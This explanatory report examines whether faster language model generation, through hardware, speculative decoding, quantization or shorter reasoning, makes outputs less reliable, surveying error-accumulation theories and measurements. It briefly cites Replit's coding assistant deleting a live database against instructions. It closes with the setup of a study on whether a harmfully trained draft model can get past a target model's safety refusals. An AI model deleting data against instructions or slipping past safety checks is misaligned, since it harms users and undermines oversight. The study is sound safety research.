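# Does faster language model generation make outputs less reliable? Speed, error propagation and the cost of checking

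## What makes generation fast, and what counts as an error

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. These models power chatbots, coding assistants and agents, which are systems that use tools such as databases or web browsers to carry out tasks over many steps. The models' speed varies widely. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) advertises up to 750 tokens a second for the model GPT-5.6 Sol, up to 14 times the company's standard speed, which implies a standard rate of a little over 50 tokens a second. People disagree about whether such speed makes the text less trustworthy, and they often mean different things by "fast" and by "error".

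### One token at a time

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning that each token they generate becomes part of the input for the next. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far. A decoding procedure then picks either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or a random one weighted by the probabilities. The model can't start computing token 101 until token 100 has been picked, because token 100 is part of the input.

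Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, divide inference into two phases. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel, and the chip's capacity for arithmetic often limits the speed. During decode, the model writes the answer one token per step. The KV cache links the two phases by storing intermediate values for earlier tokens, so the model doesn't have to recompute them at each step.

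Decode is slow mostly because the processor must read the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from memory chips again for every token. *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026) puts this at 140 gigabytes per token for a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights, compared with less than 1.4 gigabytes for the KV cache and other intermediate values. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* calculates that the H100, a common Nvidia data-centre chip, takes 24 milliseconds to read 80 gigabytes at 3.3 terabytes a second, which limits generation to about 42 tokens a second.

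A model can serve many requests with one reading of its weights. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained*, a guide to a model that drafts 256 tokens together instead of one at a time, notes that an ordinary model takes nearly as long to produce a token for one user as for each of 256 users served together. Grouping requests therefore lets an operator multiply total output, but it barely changes generation speed, the number of tokens per second for one request.

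Memory speed is usually the limit, but not always. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed three small models on four Nvidia chips and compared each result with the shortest time that memory speed would allow. In the main test, the L4, a slow chip, reached about 81% of its memory limit, while the much faster H100 reached only 27%. Chen attributes the gap to the overhead of launching the many small programs that make up each step. Removing most of that overhead made the H100 1.26 times faster and the L4 1.03 times faster, which fits that explanation, but the H100 still reached only about a third of its limit.

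### Where the waiting goes

Latency is the time from sending a request to having the complete answer. It has three parts:

latency = time to first token + (tokens written ÷ generation speed) + checking time

Time to first token includes network delay, any queue at the provider, and prefill. *Making agents fast* (Alderson, 2026) gives an illustrative request in which this wait is 1.6 seconds and generating 600 tokens at 100 tokens a second takes another 6 seconds, for a total of 7.6. If an answer must pass a check before anyone can use it, the total should also include the time spent checking. *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* (Huang, Damani and colleagues, 2025) includes the time a second model takes to score the candidate answers in its latency figures.

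A 2,500-token answer takes 50 seconds to generate at 50 tokens a second and 3.3 seconds at 750. With Alderson's 1.6 seconds at the start and, for example, a ten-second run of software tests at the end, the totals become 61.6 and 14.9 seconds, so generating tokens fifteen times faster delivers the tested answer only about four times faster. Agents benefit even less because they spend much of their time waiting for tools. In Alderson's example of a 60-second agent task, the model accounts for 24 seconds, so doubling its speed saves 12 seconds and makes the agent only 1.25 times faster.

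The number of tokens a model generates can affect the user's wait more than its speed does. Reasoning models write a long stretch of "thinking" before the visible answer, and those tokens also take time. If a model generates 60,000 thinking tokens at 750 a second, the user waits 80 seconds, compared with 50 seconds for a 2,500-token answer without thinking at 50 a second. Alderson admits to constantly overlooking this when comparing services.

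### Four ways to be faster

An operator can speed up generation by running the same computation on faster hardware. The weights, numerical precision and settings stay the same, but the chips move data more quickly, for instance by holding the weights right beside the circuits that use them. Apart from the effects of rounding, the probability of every possible output is unchanged.

Exact acceleration also keeps those probabilities, but it changes the procedure for generating tokens. The main example is speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large target model checks them all in one pass. The target can check them in parallel because the proposed tokens already exist. Under greedy decoding, the system keeps the proposals before the first one that the target would not have chosen, then adds the target's own token. One reading of the large model's weights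 can therefore yield several tokens. *SpecPilot* (2026) calls such a system lossless if its output matches what the target would have written alone, except where two tokens are almost tied and the order in which the chip adds numbers changes which one is chosen. A check at low precision fails this standard because it can change tokens that were not close to a tie.

Approximate acceleration changes the probabilities from which the system draws its output. Quantization stores the weights in fewer bits, so there is less data to read. At 4 bits, the 140 gigabytes above become about 35. Another method relaxes the check in speculative decoding and accepts some draft tokens that the target model would have rejected. How much harm these changes do depends on the method and the task, and has to be measured.

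Finally, a system can finish sooner by doing less. It can generate fewer reasoning tokens, produce one answer instead of picking the best of ten, or skip the tests. These changes may leave the computation of each token the same, but they remove work that might have prevented or caught a mistake.

Most disputes about speed and reliability confuse these four kinds of speedup, which commercial products often combine. The service in Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026) reaches 1,000 tokens a second through 4-bit weights (approximate), speculative decoding (exact) and faster low-level code (the same computation). OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 as trained to take a more direct path through a task, which is a way of doing less, and also lists speculative decoding and caching among its efficiencies. The essay *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* lists pruned reasoning, quantized weights and overclocked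 chips together as ways to reduce latency. OpenAI also concedes that real-time speed used to mean choosing a smaller or more specialized model, so people who found fast models error-prone may have been seeing the effects of model size rather than speed.

### Errors, random and systematic

An error is an output that fails the standard for its task, which can be stricter than it looks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. An attempt passes only if the company's records end up correct, with no stray changes. An agent that credits the wrong order has made an error, even if it sends a polite message confirming the refund.

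Error propagation means that an early mistake makes later mistakes more likely, because the model builds on its own text. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to keep a running total over many turns and planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. They scored each new addition separately, so a wrong starting figure did not count against the model. Accuracy at turn 100 still fell as the share of planted errors rose. Models that think before answering did not show this effect.

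Reliability is the probability that an output is acceptable and remains so when the same task is repeated. A refund agent that handles a request correctly on Monday and mishandles the identical request on Tuesday is unreliable, even if its average accuracy is good. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that average accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that always fails the same tasks from one that fails equally often but at random.

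Errors can be systematic or random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) explain the difference in *The Hot Mess of AI* with a multiple-choice question whose right answer is B. A model that picks C in every sample makes a systematic error, while a model that picks A, then D, then B, then C makes random ones. Asking again often fixes a random error but not a systematic one, because the model will pick C again.

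Real agents show both patterns. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, compares repeated runs for agents that attempted each task three times. On one group of tasks, the share that GPT-6 Astra solved at least once equalled the share it solved all three times. If it failed a task in that group once, it failed it all three times, so a second or third attempt gained nothing.

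A misaligned output goes against what developers or users intended. It can still be accurate, as when a model gives clear, correct instructions for something it was trained to refuse. Actions can also be misaligned. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

### Tries and hours

If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent try, it succeeds at least once in k tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, called pass@k, and in all k tries with probability p^k, called pass^k. The gap between them widens quickly as k grows. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rebooks flights correctly 70% of the time. Over three tries, it has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once and a 34.3% chance of succeeding every time. Pass@k is the relevant measure if something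 can pick out the good answer, as a test suite can for code, while pass^k is relevant if every try has to succeed, as when an agent serves three customers in a row.

Evaluators seldom know p, so they estimate it from repeated runs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the standard estimate of pass@k from N runs with C successes, which is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success. With 3 successes in 10 runs, 24 of the 45 possible pairs contain at least one, so pass@2 is about 53%.

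These formulas hold for a single task, and applying them to an average over many tasks gives badly wrong results. Li and colleagues ran every task 20 times, and the model Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on 51.70% of attempts. If every task had been equally hard, it would have had about a two-in-a-million chance of completing any given task in all 20 runs, and it would almost never have failed one in all 20. It actually completed 10.93% of the tasks every time and 10.65% never. Its results varied between runs on the remaining 78% or so, where another try could help. Claude Opus 5 had a modestly higher success rate per attempt, 66.50%, but it completed 47.53% of the tasks in all 20 runs, more than four times Qwen's share.

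Faster generation can raise the number of errors per hour without changing the error rate per answer. Suppose 2% of answers are wrong at any speed. Counting only the time to write 2,500 tokens per answer, a model at 50 tokens a second produces 72 answers an hour, of which 1.4 on average are wrong. At 750 tokens a second, it produces 1,080, with about 22 wrong. The hourly count rises only if people use the saved time to generate more answers. Someone who needs only 72 answers still gets 1.4 errors on average, but finishes in four minutes. Safety engineers use both kinds of measure. Among the standards that Rabanser and colleagues collect, one for industrial equipment caps the probability of a dangerous failure, while the US aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

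### Five views

The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that every extra token adds risk. In slides reported by the news site PPC Land, he gives the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct as (1 − e)^n, where e is the chance of a mistake at each token. The chip maker Cerebras (2026), which runs OpenAI's Ultrafast service, says speed alone changes nothing, since its hardware runs the same weights at the same precision. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) argues that shortcuts put errors into the text, because a relaxed check "silently rewrites the decoding distribution". Xiaomi argues that the time saved can improve reliability, as a fast model can try dozens of lines of reasoning while a slow one finishes a single answer. The view that longer reasoning can itself make outputs less reliable rests largely on Hägele and colleagues' finding that the random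 share of models' errors grows the longer the models reason.

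## The view that every extra token adds risk

LeCun pictures the possible answers to a question as a tree. Each token is a choice of branch, and only some branches lead to correct answers. The formula (1 − e)^n gives the chance that an n-token answer is correct if each token has probability e of leaving the correct part of the tree and the answer can never return to it. For a 1,000-token answer, that chance is about 37% when e is 0.001 and falls to about 14% when e doubles to 0.002.

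Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, restates this as a half-life. The chance of a correct answer halves every (ln 2)/e tokens, or about every 700 tokens at e = 0.001. Reasoning models write far more than that. To have even odds of a correct output at 60,000 tokens, a model could produce no more than about one fatal token in 87,000. LeCun holds that training can make e smaller but can't remove the problem, and the slides that PPC Land reported describe it as unfixable "without a major redesign". He still holds the broader conclusion. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he told an audience in April that large language models are not the future of AI.

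### What the argument needs

The formula rests on three premises: every token carries the same risk, errors are independent of one another, and an error is permanent. The argument doesn't need independence, the premise critics often attack. Let e₁ be the risk at the first token, e₂ the risk at the second token if the first was right, and so on. The probability that all n tokens are right is then exactly (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ), even if errors are dependent. If each of these risks is at least e, the product is at most (1 − e)^n, so the risks don't have to be equal either.

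Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proves a more general version. An output counts as acceptable if it stays within some tolerance of a correct one, for example by passing the same tests. Suppose each new token has at least a probability ε of breaking the tolerance by itself. The probability of an acceptable output of length L is then at most exp(−εL), and smaller errors lower it further by using up the tolerance. If the tolerance is based on meaning rather than exact wording, a synonym uses up none of it, so ε can be far smaller than the rate at which a model picks an unexpected word. The proof also assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error.

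The argument therefore depends on each token's risk of error staying above some minimum greater than zero, and on errors never being corrected. Whether errors are independent still matters, because if mistakes cause further mistakes, long outputs could do even worse than LeCun's formula predicts.

### Training on correct text

One old reason to think that every extra token adds risk is a mismatch that researchers call exposure bias. During basic training, a language model predicts each next token of human-written text from the correct text before it. In use, it continues its own text. Once it has written something odd, it has to continue from a context that was rare in its training text, so it is more likely to err again.

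The same problem arises in imitation learning, where a machine learns a task by copying an expert. A car trained only on recordings of good driving has no examples of how to steer back from the edge of the road. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) applies a known result from that field to text. If a model's average error per step is ε when the preceding text is correct, its total extra error over T steps of its own text lies between Tε and T²ε. The lower limit applies if mistakes don't affect later steps, while the upper limit allows for each mistake spoiling everything after it, so that each of the T steps can add up to Tε. Doubling the length therefore doubles the lower limit and quadruples the upper one. For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the range is 0.1 to 10.

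Arora and colleagues then measured where a real model fell in this range. They had a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages up to a length of 512 tokens. As a stand-in for a perfect writer, they used a copy of GPT-2 with extra training on Wikipedia. Accumulated error grew nearly with the square of the length. It was about 61% higher than a constant error rate would have produced with greedy decoding and 39% higher with ordinary random sampling, so the decoding procedure affected accumulation even with the same model.

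This result is now mostly of historical interest. GPT-2 learned only by imitation, and the study measured how far its probabilities drifted from those of the stand-in, not how many false statements it made. Developers have since added reinforcement learning, in which a model generates outputs and is rewarded for good ones. Sinha and colleagues trace this remedy to a 2015 proposal to train models on their own text so that they learn to correct mistakes instead of adding to them. Testing whether current models still accumulate errors requires newer experiments.

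### Some tokens matter more than others

In most text, a few tokens carry most of the risk. Getting a figure wrong in a calculation is worse than writing "the" for "a". Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, divide the n tokens of an output into k key tokens, which depend on distant context or outside knowledge, and the rest, which nearby words largely determine. Their formula is

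P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

where e_key and e_non are the error rates of key and other tokens. They cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context, and other work that puts the share between 5% and 10%.

Reliability can still fall with length when some tokens are riskier than others. Suppose a 1,000-token answer has 90 key tokens, each with an error rate of 0.005, and the other tokens are never wrong. The answer is correct about 64% of the time. A 10,000-token answer with the same share of key tokens has 900 of them and is correct about 1% of the time. The chance of a correct answer still decays exponentially with length, with the average error rate per token in place of e.

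Arbuzov and colleagues avoid this exponential decline by proposing that the number of key tokens, k, grows more slowly than the length of the answer, n, because even a book-length argument depends on a limited number of decisions. If k grows with the square root of n, the 10,000-token answer has about 285 key tokens and a 24% chance of being correct. If k stops at 90, the chance stays at 64%. The evidence for this slower growth is thin. If key tokens remain 9% of the total, k grows in proportion to n, and the chance of a correct answer again falls exponentially. Arbuzov and colleagues also describe their model as a synthesis of other people's findings, and nobody has measured k and both error rates together on one benchmark.

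The structure of the task also matters. Majumdar distinguishes outputs in which each token depends mainly on its neighbours, as in much code, from outputs in which distant parts constrain each other, as in a rhyming poem. Under the theory's assumptions, an early error does limited damage in the first kind but spreads through the second. Programmers may object that one wrong variable type can break a whole program. Majumdar's supporting measurements cover only 32 token positions, so they are weak evidence about long programs.

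### When mistakes lead to more mistakes

The clearest measurements of error accumulation come from very repetitive tasks. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to shift every letter in a string, add long numbers, or multiply strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. An answer counted as correct only if every position was right. If errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate, accuracy would fall exponentially with string length. It fell faster than that in all 19 combinations of model and task analysed. Accuracy stayed almost perfect for short strings, then collapsed around a characteristic length, which ranged from 7 to 344 positions.

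The team described the curves with the formula

P(all N positions correct) = exp(−β₀ · N · α^(N−1))

where β₀ is the basic error rate and α is an accumulation factor. If α is 1, the formula reduces to ordinary exponential decay. The measured factors lay between 1.003 and 1.10, which sounds harmless, but they compound. At 1.003, the error rate per position doubles each time the string grows by about 231 positions, and at 1.10 it doubles every 7 or so. Take a basic error rate of 0.0001 and a factor of 1.01. At 100 positions, the answer is fully correct 97% of the time. At 500 positions, it is correct less than 0.1% of the time, whereas a constant error rate would give 95%.

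So on these tasks LeCun's formula overestimates the accuracy of long outputs. The curves don't show why, and Hou and colleagues leave the mechanism open. In the letter task, each letter can be shifted independently, so a wrong one gives no logical reason for the next to be wrong. Longer strings may be harder to keep track of. Three other formulas also fitted the data about as well. The experiments were run with all tools switched off, whereas an agent that can run code could shift the letters with one line.

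Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of length from the effect of earlier mistakes by editing the record of past turns in their running-total task. When they corrected every earlier answer, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which is an effect of length. When they planted errors in the record, accuracy fell further, which they call self-conditioning. The length effect nearly disappeared in models with more than 200 billion weights, but these models still made more mistakes when the record contained their own earlier ones. This is probably because language models continue the patterns in their context, including patterns of mistakes.

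Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations for why Qwen3 models that think first did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce correct results instead of likely continuations. Their thinking also didn't refer back to their earlier answers, so old mistakes had less influence. Consistent with the second explanation, deleting past turns from the record also helped models that didn't think first. Telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

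The same study contains evidence against the idea that every extra token adds risk. When models had to do many additions in one turn and answer directly, even large ones such as DeepSeek-V3 failed beyond about six steps. GPT-5, which wrote out its thinking first, managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. Their answers used far more tokens but were right much more often, because the extra tokens held intermediate results that the models would otherwise have had to compute all at once. Very long reasoning can lower accuracy on other tasks, but the number of tokens alone doesn't determine the risk.

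A wrong value can also persist without causing new mistakes. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-weight model, process a ledger of 400 records one at a time with thinking off. For each record, the model had to write a running count, do a small sum and flag any duplicate. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps, but its error rate on duplicates rose from 0.0019 per step in the first half to 0.011 in the second. A single e for the whole task would hide that difference. In a later test, Serval secretly added 10 to one count in the model's record. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting correctly from the wrong number for the rest of the task. When each new message included the true count, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

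### Faults that die out

Huang, Di and Li (2026) also tested whether errors are permanent, by deliberately corrupting a model's computation. Their paper, *Not All Errors Are Equal*, studied soft errors, which are accidental changes to a single bit in a chip, caused for instance by a high-energy particle. They ran three open models with roughly 4 to 9 billion weights on 13 tasks in reasoning, languages, mathematics and coding. In each run they flipped one bit, either in a temporary result or in a stored weight. They repeated this ten times for every input and used greedy decoding, so that any change in the output came from the flip.

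Accuracy fell by up to 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice tasks and up to 5.01 points on tasks that required longer answers. The largest losses came from flips before or during the first output token, which in multiple-choice tasks is often the answer. Averaged over the three models, a flip at a random later step lowered accuracy by less than 2 points on every task, though some of these flips occurred after a short answer had already ended.

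Most temporary faults fade because very little passes from one step to the next. If a fault shifts the probabilities but greedy decoding still picks the same token, the next step receives the same text as before. Some of the disturbance can remain in the KV cache, but flips made directly in the cache lowered the three models' scores on a science quiz by only 0.23 to 0.78 points. A flipped bit in a weight is more harmful in long answers because the model reuses the damaged weight for every token. On a set of programming problems, average accuracy was 42.4% without a fault, 40.2% when a flip during prefill hit a temporary result, and 38.2% when it hit a weight.

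Faults at a few positions did much more harm than faults elsewhere. In one mathematics problem, accuracy stayed at around 100% after faults at most steps but fell by up to 10% after faults at two others. The paper suggests that such steps may produce the numbers on which the rest of the calculation depends. This supports the idea of key tokens and counts against the premise that any disturbance ruins the output. It is weaker evidence about a model's own mistakes, because a flipped bit is random damage, while a model that misreads a question writes a plausible wrong sentence that the following text builds on.

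### A model with recovery

In the online debate *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, one participant objects that language models, like people, can fix their mistakes as they write. While reasoning step by step, a model can write down a wrong estimate, then correct it and reach the right answer. The chance of a correct result then goes up again as the text gets longer, which is impossible under (1 − e)^n.

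Another participant replies with a stronger version of LeCun's point. Small differences between a model's probabilities and those of human text add up, so as an output gets longer, it looks less like the training data, and the model has few examples of how to continue well from there. The counterargument is that users only need text that makes sense, even if it isn't statistically typical of the internet. Both sides accept that recovery depends on examples. Internet text is full of small grammatical slips followed by correct sentences, so models learn to carry on past bad grammar. It has fewer examples of scientists correcting a failed line of thought, because scientists rarely publish those.

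Miranda proposes comparing LeCun's formula with a model that has two states, on track and in error. Suppose that a text on track goes wrong with probability 0.001 at each token, and that a text in error gets back on track with probability 0.05. If x is the share of time spent in error, the two flows balance when 0.05x = 0.001(1 − x), which gives

x = 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.05) ≈ 2%

The share gets close to this level within 100 tokens and then stays there, however long the text becomes. Each error lasts 20 tokens on average. Either doubling the error rate or halving the recovery rate raises the share to almost 4%. If the recovery rate is zero, the model reduces to LeCun's formula.

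In this model, as in LeCun's formula, about 37% of 1,000-token texts contain no errors. About 63% contain at least one, but only 2% are in error at the last token. The 2% is the relevant figure for a mathematics problem in which only the final answer counts. In a contract or a list of payments, every line counts, so the 63% matters even if the text later returns to being correct.

Some errors are also permanent, such as a mistaken email that an agent has already sent. The table adds a case where one error in ten is permanent and the rest can be corrected as before.

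| Length in tokens | No error anywhere | On track at the end, if all errors can be undone | On track at the end, if one error in ten is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 98% | 89% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 98% | 37% |

Even if only a small share of errors are permanent, the chance of a correct output still decays exponentially with length, though ten times more slowly. LeCun's argument therefore still applies, but only to errors that are never corrected.

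### How often agents recover

The recovery rate of 0.05 is an illustration. Measured rates for agents are fairly low, but they are not directly comparable because they count whole steps, such as a search or a database update, rather than tokens. *ReflectPO* (2026) evaluates Qwen3-8B on two tests of multi-step tool use, with a stronger model judging each step. The agent later recovered from 18.74% of its wrong steps and corrected every error in only 14.19% of the runs that contained any. Larger models may do better.

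An agent's ability to recover from a mistake depends heavily on whether it receives an error signal. In the simulated survival world of *ASIWorld* (2026), most agents eventually recovered from explicit failures, such as a rejected building site, but they struggled with forgotten details that triggered no error message. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) describes the same weakness in agents that operate computer programs over more than 60 steps. Their high-level mistakes went unnoticed for a median of 17 steps, and 60% became apparent only at the last step, when it was too late to try again.

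Evidence of a mistake helps only if an agent acts on it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used the model Claude to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The study left out runs in which agents fixed their mistakes and succeeded, so we can't calculate a recovery rate from these figures. They do show that many of the mistakes could still have been fixed after they were made. The typical mistake occurred about a fifth of the way through the run, which left plenty of time to catch it.

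*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that self-correction without external feedback doesn't reliably improve a model's reasoning and can make it worse. The survey also discusses a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which they are particularly bad at finding. If so, e and the recovery rate can both fall. A test suite or proof checker supplies information that the model didn't produce. In Majumdar's theory, a perfect checker that inspects the text at intervals and repairs any error stops the damage from spreading beyond the next inspection. Periodic checking works best when the checker can judge a part before the whole is finished, as with the syntax of a program.

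### Where speed comes in

None of these formulas includes generation speed. LeCun's uses an error rate and a length, the imitation-learning result uses an average error and a number of steps, and the two-state model adds a recovery rate. With e = 0.001 and no recovery, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct whether the model writes it in 20 seconds at 50 tokens a second or in 1.3 seconds at 750. At the same error rate, a faster model makes more errors per hour only if it writes more text in that hour.

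Speed can affect an answer's reliability only by changing one of the quantities in the formulas. A shortcut that alters the model's probabilities can raise the error rate, and skipping a test run to save time lowers the recovery rate. Length can change because people using a faster model can generate 15,000 tokens in the 20 seconds that once produced 1,000. The risk grows if the extra tokens are more lines that all have to be right, but it may shrink if they are intermediate steps or checks.

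## The view that speed alone changes nothing

If a system generates tokens sooner but with the same probabilities, its error rate per answer stays the same. The view that speed alone is harmless rests on this argument, which applies most obviously to a faster chip running the same computation. It also applies to speculative decoding, in which a small, less accurate draft model proposes most of the text. A short proof shows that the finished text still has exactly the probabilities of the large target model.

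### Drafting and checking

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, borrowed the idea from computer processors, which often start a piece of work before they know whether they will need it. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, arrived at the same method independently. Write p(x) for the probability that the target model gives to a token x, and q(x) for the probability that the draft model gives it. Each round then goes as follows:

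1. The draft model writes a few tokens, one after another.
2. The target model processes all of these proposals in a single pass, which yields its own probabilities at every position.
3. Working from left to right, the system keeps each proposed token with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). It always keeps a token that the target rates at least as likely as the draft did. If the target rates the token half as likely, the system keeps it half the time.
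4. At the first rejection, the system discards that token and everything after it. It draws a replacement from the leftover distribution, in which each token's probability is proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)).
5. If the system keeps every proposal, it draws one more token from the target's probabilities, which the pass has already produced.

Every pass of the target model therefore adds at least one token, even if the draft's first proposal fails.

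### Why the output follows the target model

Suppose there are only three possible next tokens, A, B and C, and the draft model overrates B.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's probability, p | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Draft's probability, q | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chance of keeping a proposal | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Proposed and kept | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Added as a replacement | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

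The draft proposes B half the time, and the system rejects 40% of those proposals, so it rejects a token in 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of all cases. The replacement is always A, because A is the only token with a higher probability under the target than under the draft. This raises A's probability from 0.4 to 0.6, and the bottom row matches the top one.

The same thing happens with any two distributions. A token x can enter the text in two ways. In the first, the draft proposes it and the system keeps it, which has probability

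q(x) · min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = min(p(x), q(x))

In the second, the system rejects a proposal and draws x as the replacement. The total chance of a rejection is R = 1 − Σ min(p, q), where the sum runs over all tokens. The leftover amounts max(0, p − q) also add up to R, because each of them equals p − min(p, q) and the target's probabilities sum to 1. To turn the leftovers into probabilities, the system divides them by R. The chance of a rejection followed by x is then

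R · [p(x) − min(p(x), q(x))] / R = p(x) − min(p(x), q(x))

Adding the two gives p(x), the target model's own probability. Since this holds for each token given the text before it, it also holds for whole answers. A wrong sum or a refusal is exactly as likely as it would be if the target model generated the answer alone.

The proof holds however bad the draft is, so a bad draft slows generation but doesn't make the output less accurate. If the draft model always proposes C, for example, the system keeps C one time in ten and otherwise draws A or B in the ratio 2 to 1, which again gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

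The details of the procedure matter, though. If the system drew replacements from the target's full distribution instead of the leftovers, the first example would give A a probability of 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52 and B a probability of 0.36. The draft's preference for B would then influence the text. The guarantee covers only the algorithm, so each implementation still needs testing.

### How much time it saves

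The chance that the system keeps a proposal is α = Σ min(p, q), which is 0.8 in the example with the table. If every proposal has this same chance independently, and the draft writes m tokens per round, the expected number of tokens per pass of the target model is

1 + α + α² + … + α^m = (1 − α^(m+1)) / (1 − α)

The 1 is the token that every pass produces, and α² is the chance that the first two proposals are both accepted. With five proposals, a pass produces about 3.7 tokens on average when α is 0.8, and 1.1 with the absurd draft, where α is 0.1.

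The draft model also takes time. If one of its steps takes a fraction c of the time of a target pass, the speedup is the expected number of tokens divided by 1 + mc. Leviathan and colleagues tested a translation model with 11 billion weights and a draft with 77 million. With random sampling, the pair ran 2.6 times as fast as the large model alone, and with greedy decoding, 3.4 times as fast. The pair does more arithmetic, because the target evaluates tokens that the system then throws away. At α = 0.8 and five proposals, it does 1.63 times as many operations. The extra arithmetic is worthwhile when memory speed limits the chip and its arithmetic units would otherwise sit idle.

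Chen and colleagues checked that quality held up in practice. They paired Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, with a draft model with 4 billion, and made it about twice as fast at summarizing news and 2.5 times as fast at writing code. With greedy decoding, the summaries scored 0.156 on a standard measure of overlap with reference summaries, against 0.157 without the draft model. On programming problems, the score was 47.0% with the draft model and 45.1% without. The team generated 100 programs for each of 164 problems, so the two percentages correspond to 77 and 74 problems solved, a difference well within chance.

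According to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol ran hundreds of experiments to improve its own draft model, which made token generation more than 15% more efficient. With an exact check, a flaw in the new draft model could slow generation but couldn't make the output less reliable. However, the post doesn't say which acceptance rule OpenAI uses, and a relaxed rule wouldn't guarantee that.

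### Ultrafast and other fast services

The best-known commercial test of this view is Ultrafast, a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at 750 tokens a second. OpenAI opened it to a select group of customers on 13 August 2026. It runs on chips from Cerebras, which promises the same weights, precision, architecture and reasoning settings as OpenAI's standard service. Cerebras makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer and puts 44 gigabytes of memory directly beside the processing cores. GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next.

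By contrast, OpenAI's earlier coding model GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark is fast partly because it is smaller, so any loss of reliability may come from its size.

Cerebras has published some evidence for its promise. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) reports a test on GDP-Val, a benchmark of professional work such as legal briefs and financial models. Ultrafast finished the tasks 5.6 times as fast as the standard service "with no quality degradation". Cerebras ran the test itself, and in a later post it calls the tasks a "quality-matched sample". If this means that Cerebras kept only tasks on which both services did equally well, the test can measure time saved but not any loss of quality.

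Er also describes a race on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Ultrafast took 11 hours and 11 minutes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes, with comparable accuracy. Because these are two different models, the race can't show whether speed changed either model's answers. Ultrafast answered about 224 questions an hour and Fable 5 about 32. If their accuracy was equal, Ultrafast made about seven times as many errors per hour but the same number over the whole exam.

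Nobody seems to have independently compared the quality of Ultrafast and the standard service. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, published scores for GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, five weeks before the preview. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Sol, and the firm's page on the older model, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol*, lists that model as deprecated. A tester would need roughly 8,000 independent attempts on each service to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 70% to 68% correct. Cerebras's promise is plausible, since nothing in its design requires a change to the model, but for now customers have to take it largely on trust.

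### A draft model trained to do harm

Speculative decoding has been tested more directly, on a question of safety. Developers train large models to refuse dangerous requests, but a small draft model may have had much weaker safety training. In *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (June 2026), Kadadekar examined whether the draft model's behaviour can get past the large model's check.

In the study, the target model answered each of 953 prompts twice, first alone and then with a draft model, using greedy decoding (temperature zero) both times. The prompts included harmful requests, attempts to trick the model into complying, questions about social bias and truthfulness, and ordinary knowledge questions as a control. Kadadekar ran them on three pairs of small Llama and Qwen models using vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models.

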